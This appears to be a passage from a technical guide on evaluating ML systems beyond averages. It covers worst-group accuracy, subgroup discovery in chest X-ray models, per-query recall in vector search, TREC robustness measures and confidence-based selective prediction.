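If developers know which groups are at risk, they can train a model to do well on the group where it performs worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) for this purpose. Loss measures how wrong a model's outputs are, and ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the training examples. Group DRO computes the average loss within each group and minimises the largest of these averages.

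In Waterbirds, one of the three tests, a model had to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. The researchers pasted most waterbirds onto water backgrounds and most landbirds onto land, so a model could do well on average by looking at the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the model had to identify celebrities' hair colour in photographs, and blond men were rare. In MultiNLI, it had to judge whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it, and words such as "never" were a misleading clue.

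| Average / worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3% / 60.0% | 94.8% / 41.1% | 82.5% / 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% / 76.9% | 94.7% / 41.1% | 82.0% / 66.4% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% / 86.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO alone helped little on two of the tests. A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly, including the rarest group, which left the method almost no loss to reduce. The network failed only on new images and sentences. Stopping training early kept it from memorising the rare examples, so the groups' training losses became informative.

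On Waterbirds, a model trained with early stopping but without group DRO had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. The group DRO model had almost the same average accuracy, 93.2%, but a worst-group accuracy of 86.0%.

The method needs a group label for every training example. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes later techniques that need fewer labels, for instance by giving more weight to examples that are hard for the model or by retraining only its last layer.

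### Equal scores from different models

Some differences between groups come from chance events in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers with the same data and procedure, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the network's starting values. On the standard test, the classifiers' accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's standard score did not detectably predict its accuracy on the pixelated photographs.

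D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. They found this problem in a system that looks for diabetic eye disease. Performance varied more among ten versions trained with different random seeds on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from that camera didn't easily explain the difference.

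A company that retrains its model and gets the same overall score can't assume that the old scores for each group still apply. Changing a component of a retrieval system raises a similar concern. Experts interviewed for *RAGExplorer* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) warned that a higher score can hide new, critical failures.

### Searching for failing groups automatically

Programs can search for failing groups that nobody has labelled. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the target as a group whose average loss exceeds the overall average by some threshold and whose members are as similar as possible. Without the second condition, a program could return all the errors as one group with 0% accuracy.

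Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version, clustering images by the features the model had computed. It worked well for collapsed lungs, where only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. But on X-rays of bones and joints, the clusters barely separated the subtypes the researchers already knew about.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied a more elaborate method to a model that detects an enlarged heart. They had 223,228 chest X-rays and used 80% for training, 10% for finding groups and 10% for testing. Their method is a simplified version of one called DOMINO:

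1. A separate, general-purpose image model converts each X-ray into an embedding, which a standard statistical technique then compresses.
2. The program records the heart model's prediction for the same X-ray.
3. A clustering algorithm forms groups whose members have similar embeddings and similar predictions. For an X-ray with embedding z and prediction ŷ, the fit to group j is P(j) × P(z | j) × P(ŷ | j)^γ, where γ controls how much the prediction counts. The algorithm adjusts the groups until the X-rays fit them as well as possible overall.
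4. The program assigns the test X-rays, which played no part in forming the groups, to the group that fits best.
5. The researchers compare the model's performance in each group with its performance on all the other test images.
6. They check which recorded facts, such as age, sex or camera position, are unusually common in each group.

The model's overall accuracy was 87%, but it found only 47% of the enlarged hearts. The published rates imply that about 15% of the patients had an enlarged heart, so a program that answered "no" for every X-ray would have scored about 85%.

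When the researchers divided the test images by recorded facts such as sex, race, age and other illnesses, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%. Across the 15 groups that the program found, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%, and the share of enlarged hearts detected (the sensitivity) ranged from 10% to 98%. In one group, where many patients had tubes or other support devices, the model found only 15% of the enlarged hearts, but its accuracy was 91%, so someone who checked only accuracy would have considered this one of the better groups.

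Bissoto and colleagues conclude that their groups expose larger gaps than the recorded ones. For accuracy, that conclusion depends on how the method forms groups. Because it uses the model's own predictions, it can put together X-rays that the model tends to label positive, and such a group will naturally contain many false alarms. In the group with 61% accuracy, for example, the model labeled nearly everyone positive, and about 61% of them had an enlarged heart. Without the three groups whose profiles feature positive predictions, accuracy ranges only from 83% to 92%, a narrower range than for the recorded groups. The evidence on sensitivity is stronger, since the remaining groups range from 10% to 50%, against 39% to 60% for the recorded ones. But predictions may have influenced who was in these remaining groups too.

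The researchers also tested the method on a problem with a known answer. They added two artificial marks to X-rays that were associated with disease in the training data, and the program separated all four combinations of marks. They then noticed that one poorly performing group contained many pacemakers, and tried to improve the model on that group using group DRO. Accuracy on pacemaker cases, averaged over patients with and without an enlarged heart, rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. But only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so a rise of that size could easily be chance.

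The groups also depend on the embedding model. A medical embedding model produced similar performance gaps but different groups, including a group of older patients in which the heart model found only 17% of enlarged hearts. Any search based on embeddings may miss some failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training tends to make networks less sensitive to variations irrelevant to their task, such as differences in how an image was taken. If those variations cause the errors, the embeddings may not contain the information needed to group the failures.

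There is no agreed way to compare these search methods, according to *HiBug2* (2025). One common approach is to test them on data with known failing groups. As *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes it, testers take the ten most typical members of each group a method finds and count how many belong to the known group. A good score on known failures is limited evidence that a method will find kinds of failure nobody expected.

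### Small groups and false alarms

The more finely testers divide their data, the more likely it is that at least one group will score badly by chance. Suppose the company from the first section divides its 1,000 test questions into 50 topics of 20 and tests Random, which has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly. Although Random is equally accurate on every topic, there is an 89% chance that it will score 75% or less on at least one. Anyone who reports its lowest score as a weakness without allowing for chance will be mistaken.

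One remedy is to require stronger evidence when making more comparisons. Bissoto and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Another is to shuffle the group labels many times and see how much the scores vary when the groups are meaningless. D'Amour and colleagues did this for ten versions of a model that classifies skin conditions. For most skin types, shuffling produced differences between versions as large as those observed with the true labels. The exception was type IV, with a p-value of 0.03, which would not pass a Bonferroni correction for the four types tested.

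Testing on new questions is the clearest way to check whether a topic's low score is due to chance. Random's worst topic would probably score about 90% on them, whereas Fixed would fail on parental leave again. Testers can also collect extra cases from just the suspect group, which takes much less work than enlarging the whole test.

When more data aren't available, it helps to use a pooled estimate, which moves a group's score towards the overall score, and moves it further for smaller groups. A simple version gives the group's own score a weight of n / (n + m), where n is the number of cases in the group and m is larger when groups differ less. With m = 30, a topic that scored 75% on 20 questions gets a weight of 0.4 and a pooled estimate of 84% when the overall score is 90%. But pooling can hide a real failure. With the same weights, a topic that scored 0% would get an estimate of 54%,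 so testers should look at the original score too.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT Health how urgently patients in written cases needed care. In the 480 responses to cases with a single correct answer, the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough 9% of the time, but for emergencies it did so 52% of the time. The emergency figure may rest on little data, because the study presented each case in 16 versions and so had far fewer distinct cases than responses. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the message included a statement meant to sway the judgement, and whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care.

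That 52% comes from 64 responses about only two conditions. The chatbot underestimated the urgency of a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, in 5 of 32. It never underestimated the urgency in 128 other responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. Across all six conditions, the rate is 17%. The failure on this asthma case is well established for the format tested, but the figure for emergencies in general depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

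The evaluation format may also have contributed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the chatbot had to choose a single letter and could not ask clarifying questions, unlike in an ordinary conversation.

A small test can also miss a real difference. ChatGPT Health underestimated urgency in 19 of 112 responses for Black patients and 16 of 112 for white patients. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.51 to 7.53. The odds of such an error for Black patients could have been anywhere from about half to more than seven times the odds for white patients.

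### The cost of helping the worst group

Improving accuracy on the worst group can lower a model's overall accuracy. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO with early stopping lowered average accuracy by 4.1 points on Waterbirds, 3.0 on CelebA and 1.1 on MultiNLI, while raising worst-group accuracy by 26, 47 and 12 points. The size of the drop depends partly on the technique. On Waterbirds, a strong penalty on large network weights brought worst-group accuracy to 84.6% and lowered average accuracy by only 0.7 points. The drop also depends on the mix of cases, because these averages reflect the mix in the training data, where the hardest groups are rare. If those groups were more common in use, group DRO could raise the average as well.

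Users may still resist the change. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to keep using the biased face-search system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. But the number of potential suspects doesn't show how many of the matches were correct.

If a training procedure is underspecified, developers can train several versions with different random seeds and choose the one that does best on the difficult group, with little or no loss of average accuracy. They then need fresh data to check that the chosen version's result wasn't due to luck.

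An operator can also leave the model unchanged and send the group's cases to a person, as the company could with questions about parental leave. Bissoto and colleagues suggest this for groups in which their model rarely detects an enlarged heart. Their method can assign a new X-ray to a group without knowing the correct diagnosis, so a hospital could identify these patients before relying on the model's answer.

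## How can a search with high average recall fail some queries completely?

A search with a mean Recall@10 of 0.9 may return nine of the ten correct items for every query, or all ten for 90% of queries and none for the rest. The failing queries are often positioned among the embeddings in a way that makes their neighbours hard for the index to find, but they need not share a topic or anything else a person would recognise.

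### How an index finds nearby vectors

Each stored embedding, or vector, is a point in a space that often has hundreds of dimensions. Exact search computes the distance from the query to every stored point. Approximate nearest-neighbour search computes only a small share of those distances, and most methods use a graph or partitions.

A graph index links each stored vector to some of the vectors near it. HNSW and DiskANN are well-known examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robustness*, describe the search as a greedy walk:

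1. The search starts from a fixed entry point and computes its distance from the query.
2. It follows the links from that point, computes the distance to each linked vector, and moves to the closest.
3. Along the way it keeps a list of the best vectors found so far, up to a fixed length, and continues from the closest one it hasn't yet explored.
4. When nothing new gets onto the list, it stops and returns the K closest vectors on it.

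The walk can only follow links, so it stops when every link from the vectors on its list leads away from the query, even if much closer vectors lie in another part of the graph. When Wang and colleagues examined several HNSW queries with low recall, they found that the walk had entered the wrong region and stopped at the closest vector there. A longer list makes the walk more likely to escape such a region, but requires computing more distances.

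A partition index, such as IVFFlat or ScaNN, works differently:

1. Before any query arrives, a clustering algorithm divides the vectors into partitions and computes the centre of each.
2. The search compares the query with the centres and chooses the closest few partitions.
3. It compares the query with the vectors in those partitions and returns the K closest.

With 10 million vectors in 10,000 partitions, a search of 20 partitions covers about 20,000 vectors, or 0.2% of the collection. It misses any neighbour in a partition it didn't search, even one just across a boundary. Queries are hard when their neighbours are scattered over many partitions. But the search usually finds some of these neighbours, because it compares the query with partition centres from across the whole collection before choosing which partitions to search. In one test of IVFFlat, searching 8 of 10,000 partitions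 found at least one of the ten nearest vectors for 98% of queries, and at least three for 91%.

### Robustness-δ@K

Wang and colleagues compared the two designs on MSMARCO, a collection of 8.8 million text passages, using about 6,900 questions. They adjusted ScaNN and DiskANN until each had a mean Recall@10 of 0.9. DiskANN then found all ten nearest passages for 76.6% of the questions and none for 4.8%, while ScaNN found none for 0.9%.

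They propose a measure that shows this difference. Robustness-δ@K is the share of queries whose Recall@K is at least δ, where δ is the lowest recall that the application can accept. For m queries with recalls R₁ to R_m:

Robustness-δ@K = (number of queries with Rᵢ ≥ δ) / m

Robustness-0.1@10 is the share of queries for which the search finds at least one of the ten nearest items. On MSMARCO, it was 0.991 for ScaNN and 0.952 for DiskANN.

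Suppose a developer tests two indexes, A and B, on ten queries:

| | Index A | Index B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@10 for each query | 1, 1, 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Mean Recall@10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Robustness-0.1@10 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Robustness-0.9@10 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Robustness-1@10 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Index A is often slightly incomplete but never fails badly. Index B is perfect except for one query, for which it finds nothing. Which is better depends on the threshold δ. Mean Recall@10 equals the average of Robustness-δ@10 over δ = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, so if two indexes have the same mean and one does better at low thresholds, it must do worse at some higher threshold.

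Real indexes showed this trade-off too. In text searches of 10 million images, again at a mean recall of 0.9, ScaNN missed all ten nearest images for fewer than 0.03% of queries, compared with about 2.1% for DiskANN. But DiskANN found at least nine of the ten for 81% of queries, compared with about three-quarters for ScaNN.

The pattern held across all four collections in the study, though the gap was tiny on one with few hard queries. An index called Puck provides further evidence that the walk through the graph causes these failures. Puck divides its vectors into partitions but refines the search with a graph, and on MSMARCO it failed much as DiskANN did, finding nothing for 3.4% of questions.

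Developers can reduce these failures by making a graph search more thorough, but this makes it much slower. On the image collection, the most thorough HNSW setting found at least three of the ten nearest items for 99.88% of queries, but it handled only 451 queries per second. IVFFlat did so for 99.75% of queries while handling 3,395 per second.

The choice of measure can therefore change which product a developer chooses. In the usual comparison of speed against mean recall, a commercial graph index from Zilliz beat every other index on this collection. When Wang and colleagues also required a Robustness-0.3@10 above 0.99, none of the Zilliz settings they tested met that requirement, but ScaNN did.

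### Does a missed neighbour spoil the answer?

Mean recall is not a good guide to the quality of answers in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), because a missed passage does more damage when a question's recall is already low. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer the MSMARCO questions from the retrieved passages, and another model judged the answers. At a recall of 0.4, the answers kept over 91% of the accuracy that exact search gave. This fell to 70% at a recall of 0.2 and 40% at 0.1.

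Missing six neighbours therefore lowers accuracy only slightly, but missing the last few as well lowers it a lot. Two questions with a recall of 0.5 each would keep more than 91% of their accuracy, while a pair with recalls of 1 and 0 would keep at most about 70%, despite having the same mean recall. Low-recall questions may also be harder to answer for other reasons, which could exaggerate the drop.

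The comparison between indexes avoids that problem because both were tested on the same questions. ScaNN at a mean recall of 0.90 produced as many correct answers as DiskANN at 0.96, and handled 25,054 queries per second compared with DiskANN's 14,606.

Some questions need several searches, such as those in HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. On these too, a partition index gave the same accuracy as a graph index with higher mean recall. The agents searched again after failed searches on over 60% of the questions, but two-thirds of the retries still found nothing relevant. In an unchanged graph, an identical query normally follows the same path and fails again, so these failures are more like Fixed's than Random's. A reworded query may not help much either if its embedding is close to the original's.

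However, most RAG systems can probably tolerate missed neighbours. On MSMARCO, exact search led to correct answers for 76.7% of questions, and ScaNN at a mean recall of 0.90 led to correct answers for 74.9%. Approximation therefore lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, while 23.3% of questions went wrong even with exact search. On HotpotQA, when a larger model had to answer from retrieved text alone, its accuracy was 55.5% with exact search, 54.2% with IVFFlat and 53.0% with HNSW. A developer with these results would probably gain more from a better embedding or language model than from a better index.

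An index's recall measures how closely its results match those of exact search, which finds the nearest vectors. Whether those vectors belong to the most relevant documents depends on the embedding model. A search with perfect recall can therefore return ten useless passages, and one with zero recall can still return the answer if it was in the eleventh-nearest passage. Wang and colleagues suggest that DiskANN's 4.8% could mean about 5% of users get no relevant results, but recall alone can't establish that.

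How far off the returned items are also matters. In HNSW searches of the image collection with a recall of 0.3 or less, only 9% of the returned vectors were among the ten nearest, about half ranked between 11th and 100th out of 10 million, and over 41% ranked below 100th. Some of the vectors ranked 11th to 100th may still be good results. IVFFlat's failures were milder, with under 2% of the returned vectors outside the nearest 100.

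Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, also accept that missing some neighbours does little harm in RAG and recommendation, where one good result can replace another. For 92% of queries on a collection of image descriptors they studied, the 100 nearest vectors were almost equally close, with none more than 1.1 times as far from the query as the nearest.

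A RAG developer needs to test both whether the index finds the same documents as exact search and whether those documents answer the question. The first test requires no human judgement, so it can cover thousands of real queries. The second requires people, or a model that has been checked against people. If the documents are poor even with exact search, adjusting the index won't fix the problem.

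### Measuring relevance on the worst topics

Researchers who test search engines for relevance found the problem with averages long before vector indexes became common. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where teams test their systems on shared topics and assessors judge which documents are relevant. In 2003 TREC added a Robust track. In *Overview of the TREC 2003 Robust Retrieval Track*, Voorhees wrote that the track aimed to make retrieval more consistent by focusing on the topics where systems did badly. Voorhees argued that users remember abject failures and give up on a system after a few, yet averages over topics hardly penalise such failures.

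The standard average was mean average precision (MAP). To compute average precision for one topic, the evaluator goes down the ranked results and, at each relevant document, records the share of results so far that are relevant. The topic's score is the mean of these shares, counting zero for each relevant document the system never found. MAP is the mean of the scores over all topics, so raising one topic's score from 0.01 to 0.02 increases MAP by the same amount as raising another's from 0.50 to 0.51.

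Voorhees (2004), in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Robust Track*, used 250 topics to study a version with a geometric mean, now usually called GMAP:

GMAP = (AP₁ × AP₂ × … × AP_n)^(1/n)

Here APᵢ is the average precision for topic i. Doubling any topic's score has the same effect on GMAP, so going from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as going from 0.40 to 0.80. A system that scores 0.5 on each of two topics and one that scores 0.9 and 0.1 both have a MAP of 0.5, but their GMAPs are 0.5 and 0.3. A single zero would make the product zero, so evaluators replace zeros with a small positive number.

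The 2004 results suggested that GMAP gave suitable emphasis to topics with poor results and was more stable than other measures with that aim. *Overview of the TREC 2005 Robust Retrieval Track* (Voorhees, 2005) explains that GMAP became the track's main measure the next year, when the track used 50 topics that had already proved difficult with a different set of documents. One entry that year, from Queens College in New York, had a MAP of 0.2303 and a GMAP of 0.1252, according to NIST's *Robust track results*. The gap between the two scores reflects how unevenly the entry performed across topics.

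GMAP is harder to interpret than Robustness-δ@K, because a score of 0.1252 isn't a share of anything. In *Towards Robustness*, Wang and colleagues compared their measure with MAP and several others, but not with GMAP, which would have been a natural rival. They found that MAP, computed against the exact nearest neighbours, added almost nothing to mean recall, which explained over 98% of MAP's variance across index settings. Percentiles often gave different settings the same score. With ten neighbours, recall can take only eleven values, and on the harder collections the recall that 99% of queries reached was zero for over 60% of settings.

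A third approach asks which queries a new system makes worse. Lidan Wang, Paul Bennett and Kevyn Collins-Thompson proposed a risk-sensitive measure for this in 2012, and TREC's Web track used it in 2013 and 2014 under the name URisk, as *On The Pluses and Minuses of Risk* recounts. It compares a system with a baseline on each of c topics:

URisk = (total gains − (1 + α) × total losses) / c

When α is 0, this is the ordinary difference between the two means. When α is 5, each loss counts six times as much as an equal gain.

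Whether one 2013 entry from the University of Glasgow beat the baseline depended on α. NIST's *Web Track results* report its advantage on NDCG@20, a score that rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the first 20 results. The advantage was 0.0642 with α at 0, 0.0101 with α at 1, and −0.2065 with α at 5. The first two figures imply an average gain of about 0.118 per topic and an average loss of about 0.054. The entry was therefore better than the baseline on average, but worse for anyone who minds a loss more than about 2.2 times as much as an equal gain.

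The result also depends on the baseline. For 2014, the organisers asked systems to manage risk against several baselines, including one that teams could supply themselves (Collins-Thompson, Macdonald and colleagues, 2015, *TREC 2014 Web Track Overview*).

Comparing the new system with the old one is especially useful when a company replaces its vector index. Two indexes can have identical Robustness-δ@K at every threshold and still fail different queries. People whose searches stopped working would notice, but neither mean recall nor the robustness score would show the change.

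### A limit on failure for every query

These measures describe only the queries in a test, and a new query may be harder than any of them. Loh and Lee tuned three kinds of index to a mean recall of 0.99, then tested them on queries they hadn't used for tuning. When the queries resembled the stored data and the search returned 100 items, between 5.0% and 19.2% of queries had a recall below 0.99. Some queries will nearly always fall below the mean, and a query here could do so by missing only two of the 100 items.

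The results were much worse when the queries differed from the data, such as text searches for images. Developers who have no record of real queries often tune with stored vectors instead. With indexes tuned that way, 51.4% to 99.6% of real queries had recall below 0.99, and 8.1% to 95.8% had recall below 0.9. Tuning on 1,000 real queries reduced the share below 0.99 to between 4.5% and 18.7%, in the cases where the index could reach the target mean.

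Missed items are unacceptable in some applications. If a search for copies of a banned image misses one, that copy keeps circulating. A database may also count or combine the items that a search returns, so one missed item can make the answer wrong. When Loh and Lee computed the five most common tags among the results, indexes tuned to a mean recall of 0.99 gave a different answer from exact search for up to 27% of queries.

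Their alternative, PQR-Search, limits the probability that any given query falls below a chosen recall. It divides the vectors into partitions but checks all of them, most only through a short code. To build the codes, it draws a random rotation of the space, which leaves all distances unchanged. For each stored vector it takes the offset from the centre of its partition, rotates it, and records only whether each coordinate is positive or negative. A search then has three steps:

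1. It computes exact distances to the vectors in the two nearest partitions. The Kth smallest of these distances becomes the search radius. All K true nearest neighbours must lie within it, because no other K vectors can be closer.
2. It uses the codes to estimate whether each remaining vector could lie within the radius. It discards a vector only if the estimate puts it outside by more than a safety margin, or if simple geometry already rules it out.
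3. It computes exact distances for the vectors that survive, shrinks the radius as it finds closer ones, and returns the K nearest.

The estimate in step 2 relies on a standard formula for the distance d between the query and a stored vector:

d² = x² + y² − 2xyρ

Here x is the distance from the stored vector to the centre of its partition, y is the distance from the query to that centre, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two offsets from the centre. The system has exact values for x and y, so only ρ is uncertain, and the system estimates it from the code.

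The system can discard a true neighbour only if the error in that estimate exceeds the margin. Because the rotation is random, the scaled error follows the same known distribution for any data and query. The system can therefore set the margin so that it discards any particular true neighbour with probability at most β.

The expected number of missed neighbours is then at most Kβ. If the application allows m misses, the search fails when it misses m + 1 or more. Markov's inequality says that the probability of a count reaching some number is at most its expected value divided by that number, so:

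P(failure) ≤ Kβ / (m + 1)

Suppose a search returns 100 items and the probability that its recall falls below 0.9 must be under 1%. Then m is 10 and β is 0.01 × 11 / 100, or 0.11%. The argument doesn't require the misses to be independent. It would not work for an ordinary graph search, which has no information about the vectors it never visits.

The argument requires the queries and updates to be independent of the rotation. An attacker who knows the rotation can insert vectors that the codes will wrongly rule out. In a simulation of this attack, 67 of 68 queries failed. When Loh and Lee tested the same vectors with 24 fresh rotations, the average failure rate was 0.49%, within the 5% they had allowed. Operators therefore have to keep the random seed secret. Ordinary feedback can also break the independence, for example when a service stores an uploaded image only if the search finds no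 copy of it. For some decisions of this kind, Loh and Lee prove a weaker limit that grows with the number of such decisions since the last change of rotation.

The probability also refers to the random draw of the rotation, not to repeated attempts. Once the index is built, a query that fails tends to keep failing, as with Fixed. In a test with deliberately loose settings, a query that failed had an 87% to 88% chance of failing again at the next step if the index hadn't been reorganised in between. If it had been reorganised, the chance was 41% to 52% with the same rotation and 1.3% to 6.7% with a newly drawn one.

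In tests on fixed collections, PQR-Search missed its recall target in 45 of 4,176,000 trials, far fewer than its guarantee allowed. The guarantee limits the failure rate for each query, whatever the mix of queries, whereas guarantees from conformal prediction hold only on average over queries like those used for calibration.

### What the guarantee costs

When PQR-Search was set to return exact results with a failure probability of at most 1%, at most 0.1% of its test queries had a recall below 0.99, compared with 3.3% to 29.2% for an HNSW index tuned to a mean recall of 0.99. But PQR-Search took 2.5 times as long per query, as a geometric mean over the 15 of 18 settings in which HNSW reached its target on the tuning queries. It was faster than HNSW on some image collections but took 15 to 40 times as long on MSMARCO.

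For a fairer comparison, a developer could also tune HNSW so that at most 1% of the tuning queries fall below 0.99 recall. HNSW met that target in only 10 of the 18 settings, and in those PQR-Search was about 1.1 times as fast. HNSW was still clearly faster at a lower recall target of 0.9. It was also 4.8 times as fast on two collections of 100 million vectors whose queries resembled the data, even at the 0.99 target. The guarantee therefore sacrifices the least speed when queries are unusual and targets are strict, which is where ordinary indexes perform worst.

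It also survives changes to the collection, which can degrade an ordinary index. In one experiment, Loh and Lee built indexes on half of an image collection and tuned them to a mean recall of 0.99. They then updated the indexes five times without retuning, each time adding 10% of the collection and deleting the oldest 10%. The share of queries with recall below 0.99 rose from 13.5% to 22.3% for IVFFlat and from 7.9% to 17.5% for Quake, an index designed to maintain a recall target during updates.

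The ordinary indexes failed on fewer queries than before when new vectors arrived one cluster at a time and nothing was deleted. Across eleven tests, which applied three patterns of updates to five collections, PQR-Search failed to return the exact result in 219 of 540,000 trials. Its highest failure rate at any single point was 7 in 3,000, or 0.23%, below the permitted 1%.

A longer test used a public sequence of 32 insertions, 10 deletions and 33 searches. PQR-Search's failure rate never exceeded 0.17%, while an IVFFlat index tuned at the start to be exact for 99% of queries later failed on up to 4.2%. FreshDiskANN, a graph index designed for updates, answered individual queries up to 2.7 times as fast as PQR-Search, but 18.5% of its queries fell below a recall of 0.99.

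PQR-Search spent 98% of its time in that test on updates, because the sequence contained few queries. When the queries ran in batches, exhaustive search finished the whole sequence in 105 seconds, while PQR-Search took 151. A collection that changes constantly and gets few queries may not need an approximate index.

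## Can the system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A system with ordinary accuracy can be dependable if it declines the cases it would get wrong. Suppose an assistant would get 900 of 1,000 questions right, and passes 200 of the 1,000 to a person. If those 200 include 80 of the 100 questions it would have got wrong, it makes 20 errors on the other 800, an accuracy of 97.5%. If it picks the 200 at random, it avoids about 20 errors, and its accuracy on the rest stays at about 90%.

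Even with the good selection, the assistant declines 120 questions that it would have answered correctly. That number depends on the confidence score used to choose which questions to decline. The score may be a number that the model outputs with its answer, or a measure of how well repeated answers agree. *CalibraRL* (2026) uses the average probability that the model gave to each piece of text in its answer.

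### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. It discriminates if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) points out that a score can be calibrated without discriminating. If a system gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, the score is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

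Researchers commonly use these measures:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin: ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|. Zero is perfect.
- AUROC measures discrimination. It is the same measure as the AUC of the collapsed-lung model, but here it is the chance that a right answer has a higher score than a wrong one, with ties counting as half.
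- The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination raise it.

The table applies them to three possible scores for the assistant with 900 right answers. The groups of 800 and 200 are the same as before.

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
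| 90% for every question | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| 97.5% for the 800, 60% for the 200 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.068 |
| 100% for the 800, 99% for the 200 | 0.098 | 0.83 | 0.098 |

The third score has the worst calibration, but an operator who declines everything below 100% still gets 97.5% accuracy on the rest. A person who sees "99%" beside an answer that has a 60% chance of being right could be misled. The operator can correct the labels by checking how often answers at each level were right. Relabelling can't help the first score, because it gives every question the same number. Deciding what to decline depends on discrimination, which the Princeton researchers found had improved less in agents than calibration had.

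### The cost of declining

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers. A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate on answered cases against coverage. The assistant's curve shows 10% error at full coverage and 2.5% at 80% coverage. If it declined at random, the curve would be flat at 10%. The area under the curve (AURC) averages the error rate over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend reporting risk–coverage behaviour because errors and refusals do more harm in some uses than in others.

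The opening example, in which declining to answer removed 80% of the errors and lost 13% of the right answers, was generous. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5%, also an 80% reduction, meant discarding 52% of the right answers. The 5% appears to be a share of all questions, including those the model declined. If so, the model would answer 36% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly, so about one in eight of its answers would still be wrong.

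Yona and colleagues found that AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 in published tests of factual question answering. Even at 0.85, the same cut in errors would lose about 28% of right answers. Keeping that loss below 5% would require an AUROC of about 0.95. Some of the tests used models as old as GPT-4, so current models may do better.

Even when a system can pick out its weakest answers, the rest may still contain too many errors. In *AB-RAG* (2026), a confidence estimator split the answers of a RAG system into two groups. On one set of trivia questions, none of the 61 low-confidence answers exactly matched the reference answer, while 57.6% of the high-confidence ones did. On HotpotQA, the figures were zero and 36.5%. Declining the low-confidence answers would therefore have lost no correct answers by this measure, but many of the remaining answers would have been wrong. Exact matching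 can reject a right answer that is worded differently, but it's still hard to call answers dependable when only 36.5% of them match.

Yona and colleagues suggest giving uncertain answers with a warning instead of withholding them. The wording would reflect whether the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. This would help users of Random, but Fixed would still give confident wrong answers about parental leave. Yona and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes and think only more knowledge will remove them.

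### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses past cases to set a threshold with a known failure rate. It returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Suppose a hospital wants a program to list possible diagnoses, with the right one on the list at least 90% of the time:

1. The hospital collects calibration data, say 999 cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training the model.
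2. For each case, it computes how badly the right diagnosis fits the model's output, for example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave it.
3. It sorts these 999 scores and takes the 900th smallest as the threshold. With n cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, the program lists every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

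If the new patient is like the others, the score of the right diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th among theirs, so it has at least a 90% chance of being in the first 900, which puts the diagnosis on the list. This works even if the model is inaccurate, though a poor model will produce long lists. *Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an equivalent rule, which is to use the smallest threshold at which the number of misses in the calibration data, plus one, is at most α(n + 1).

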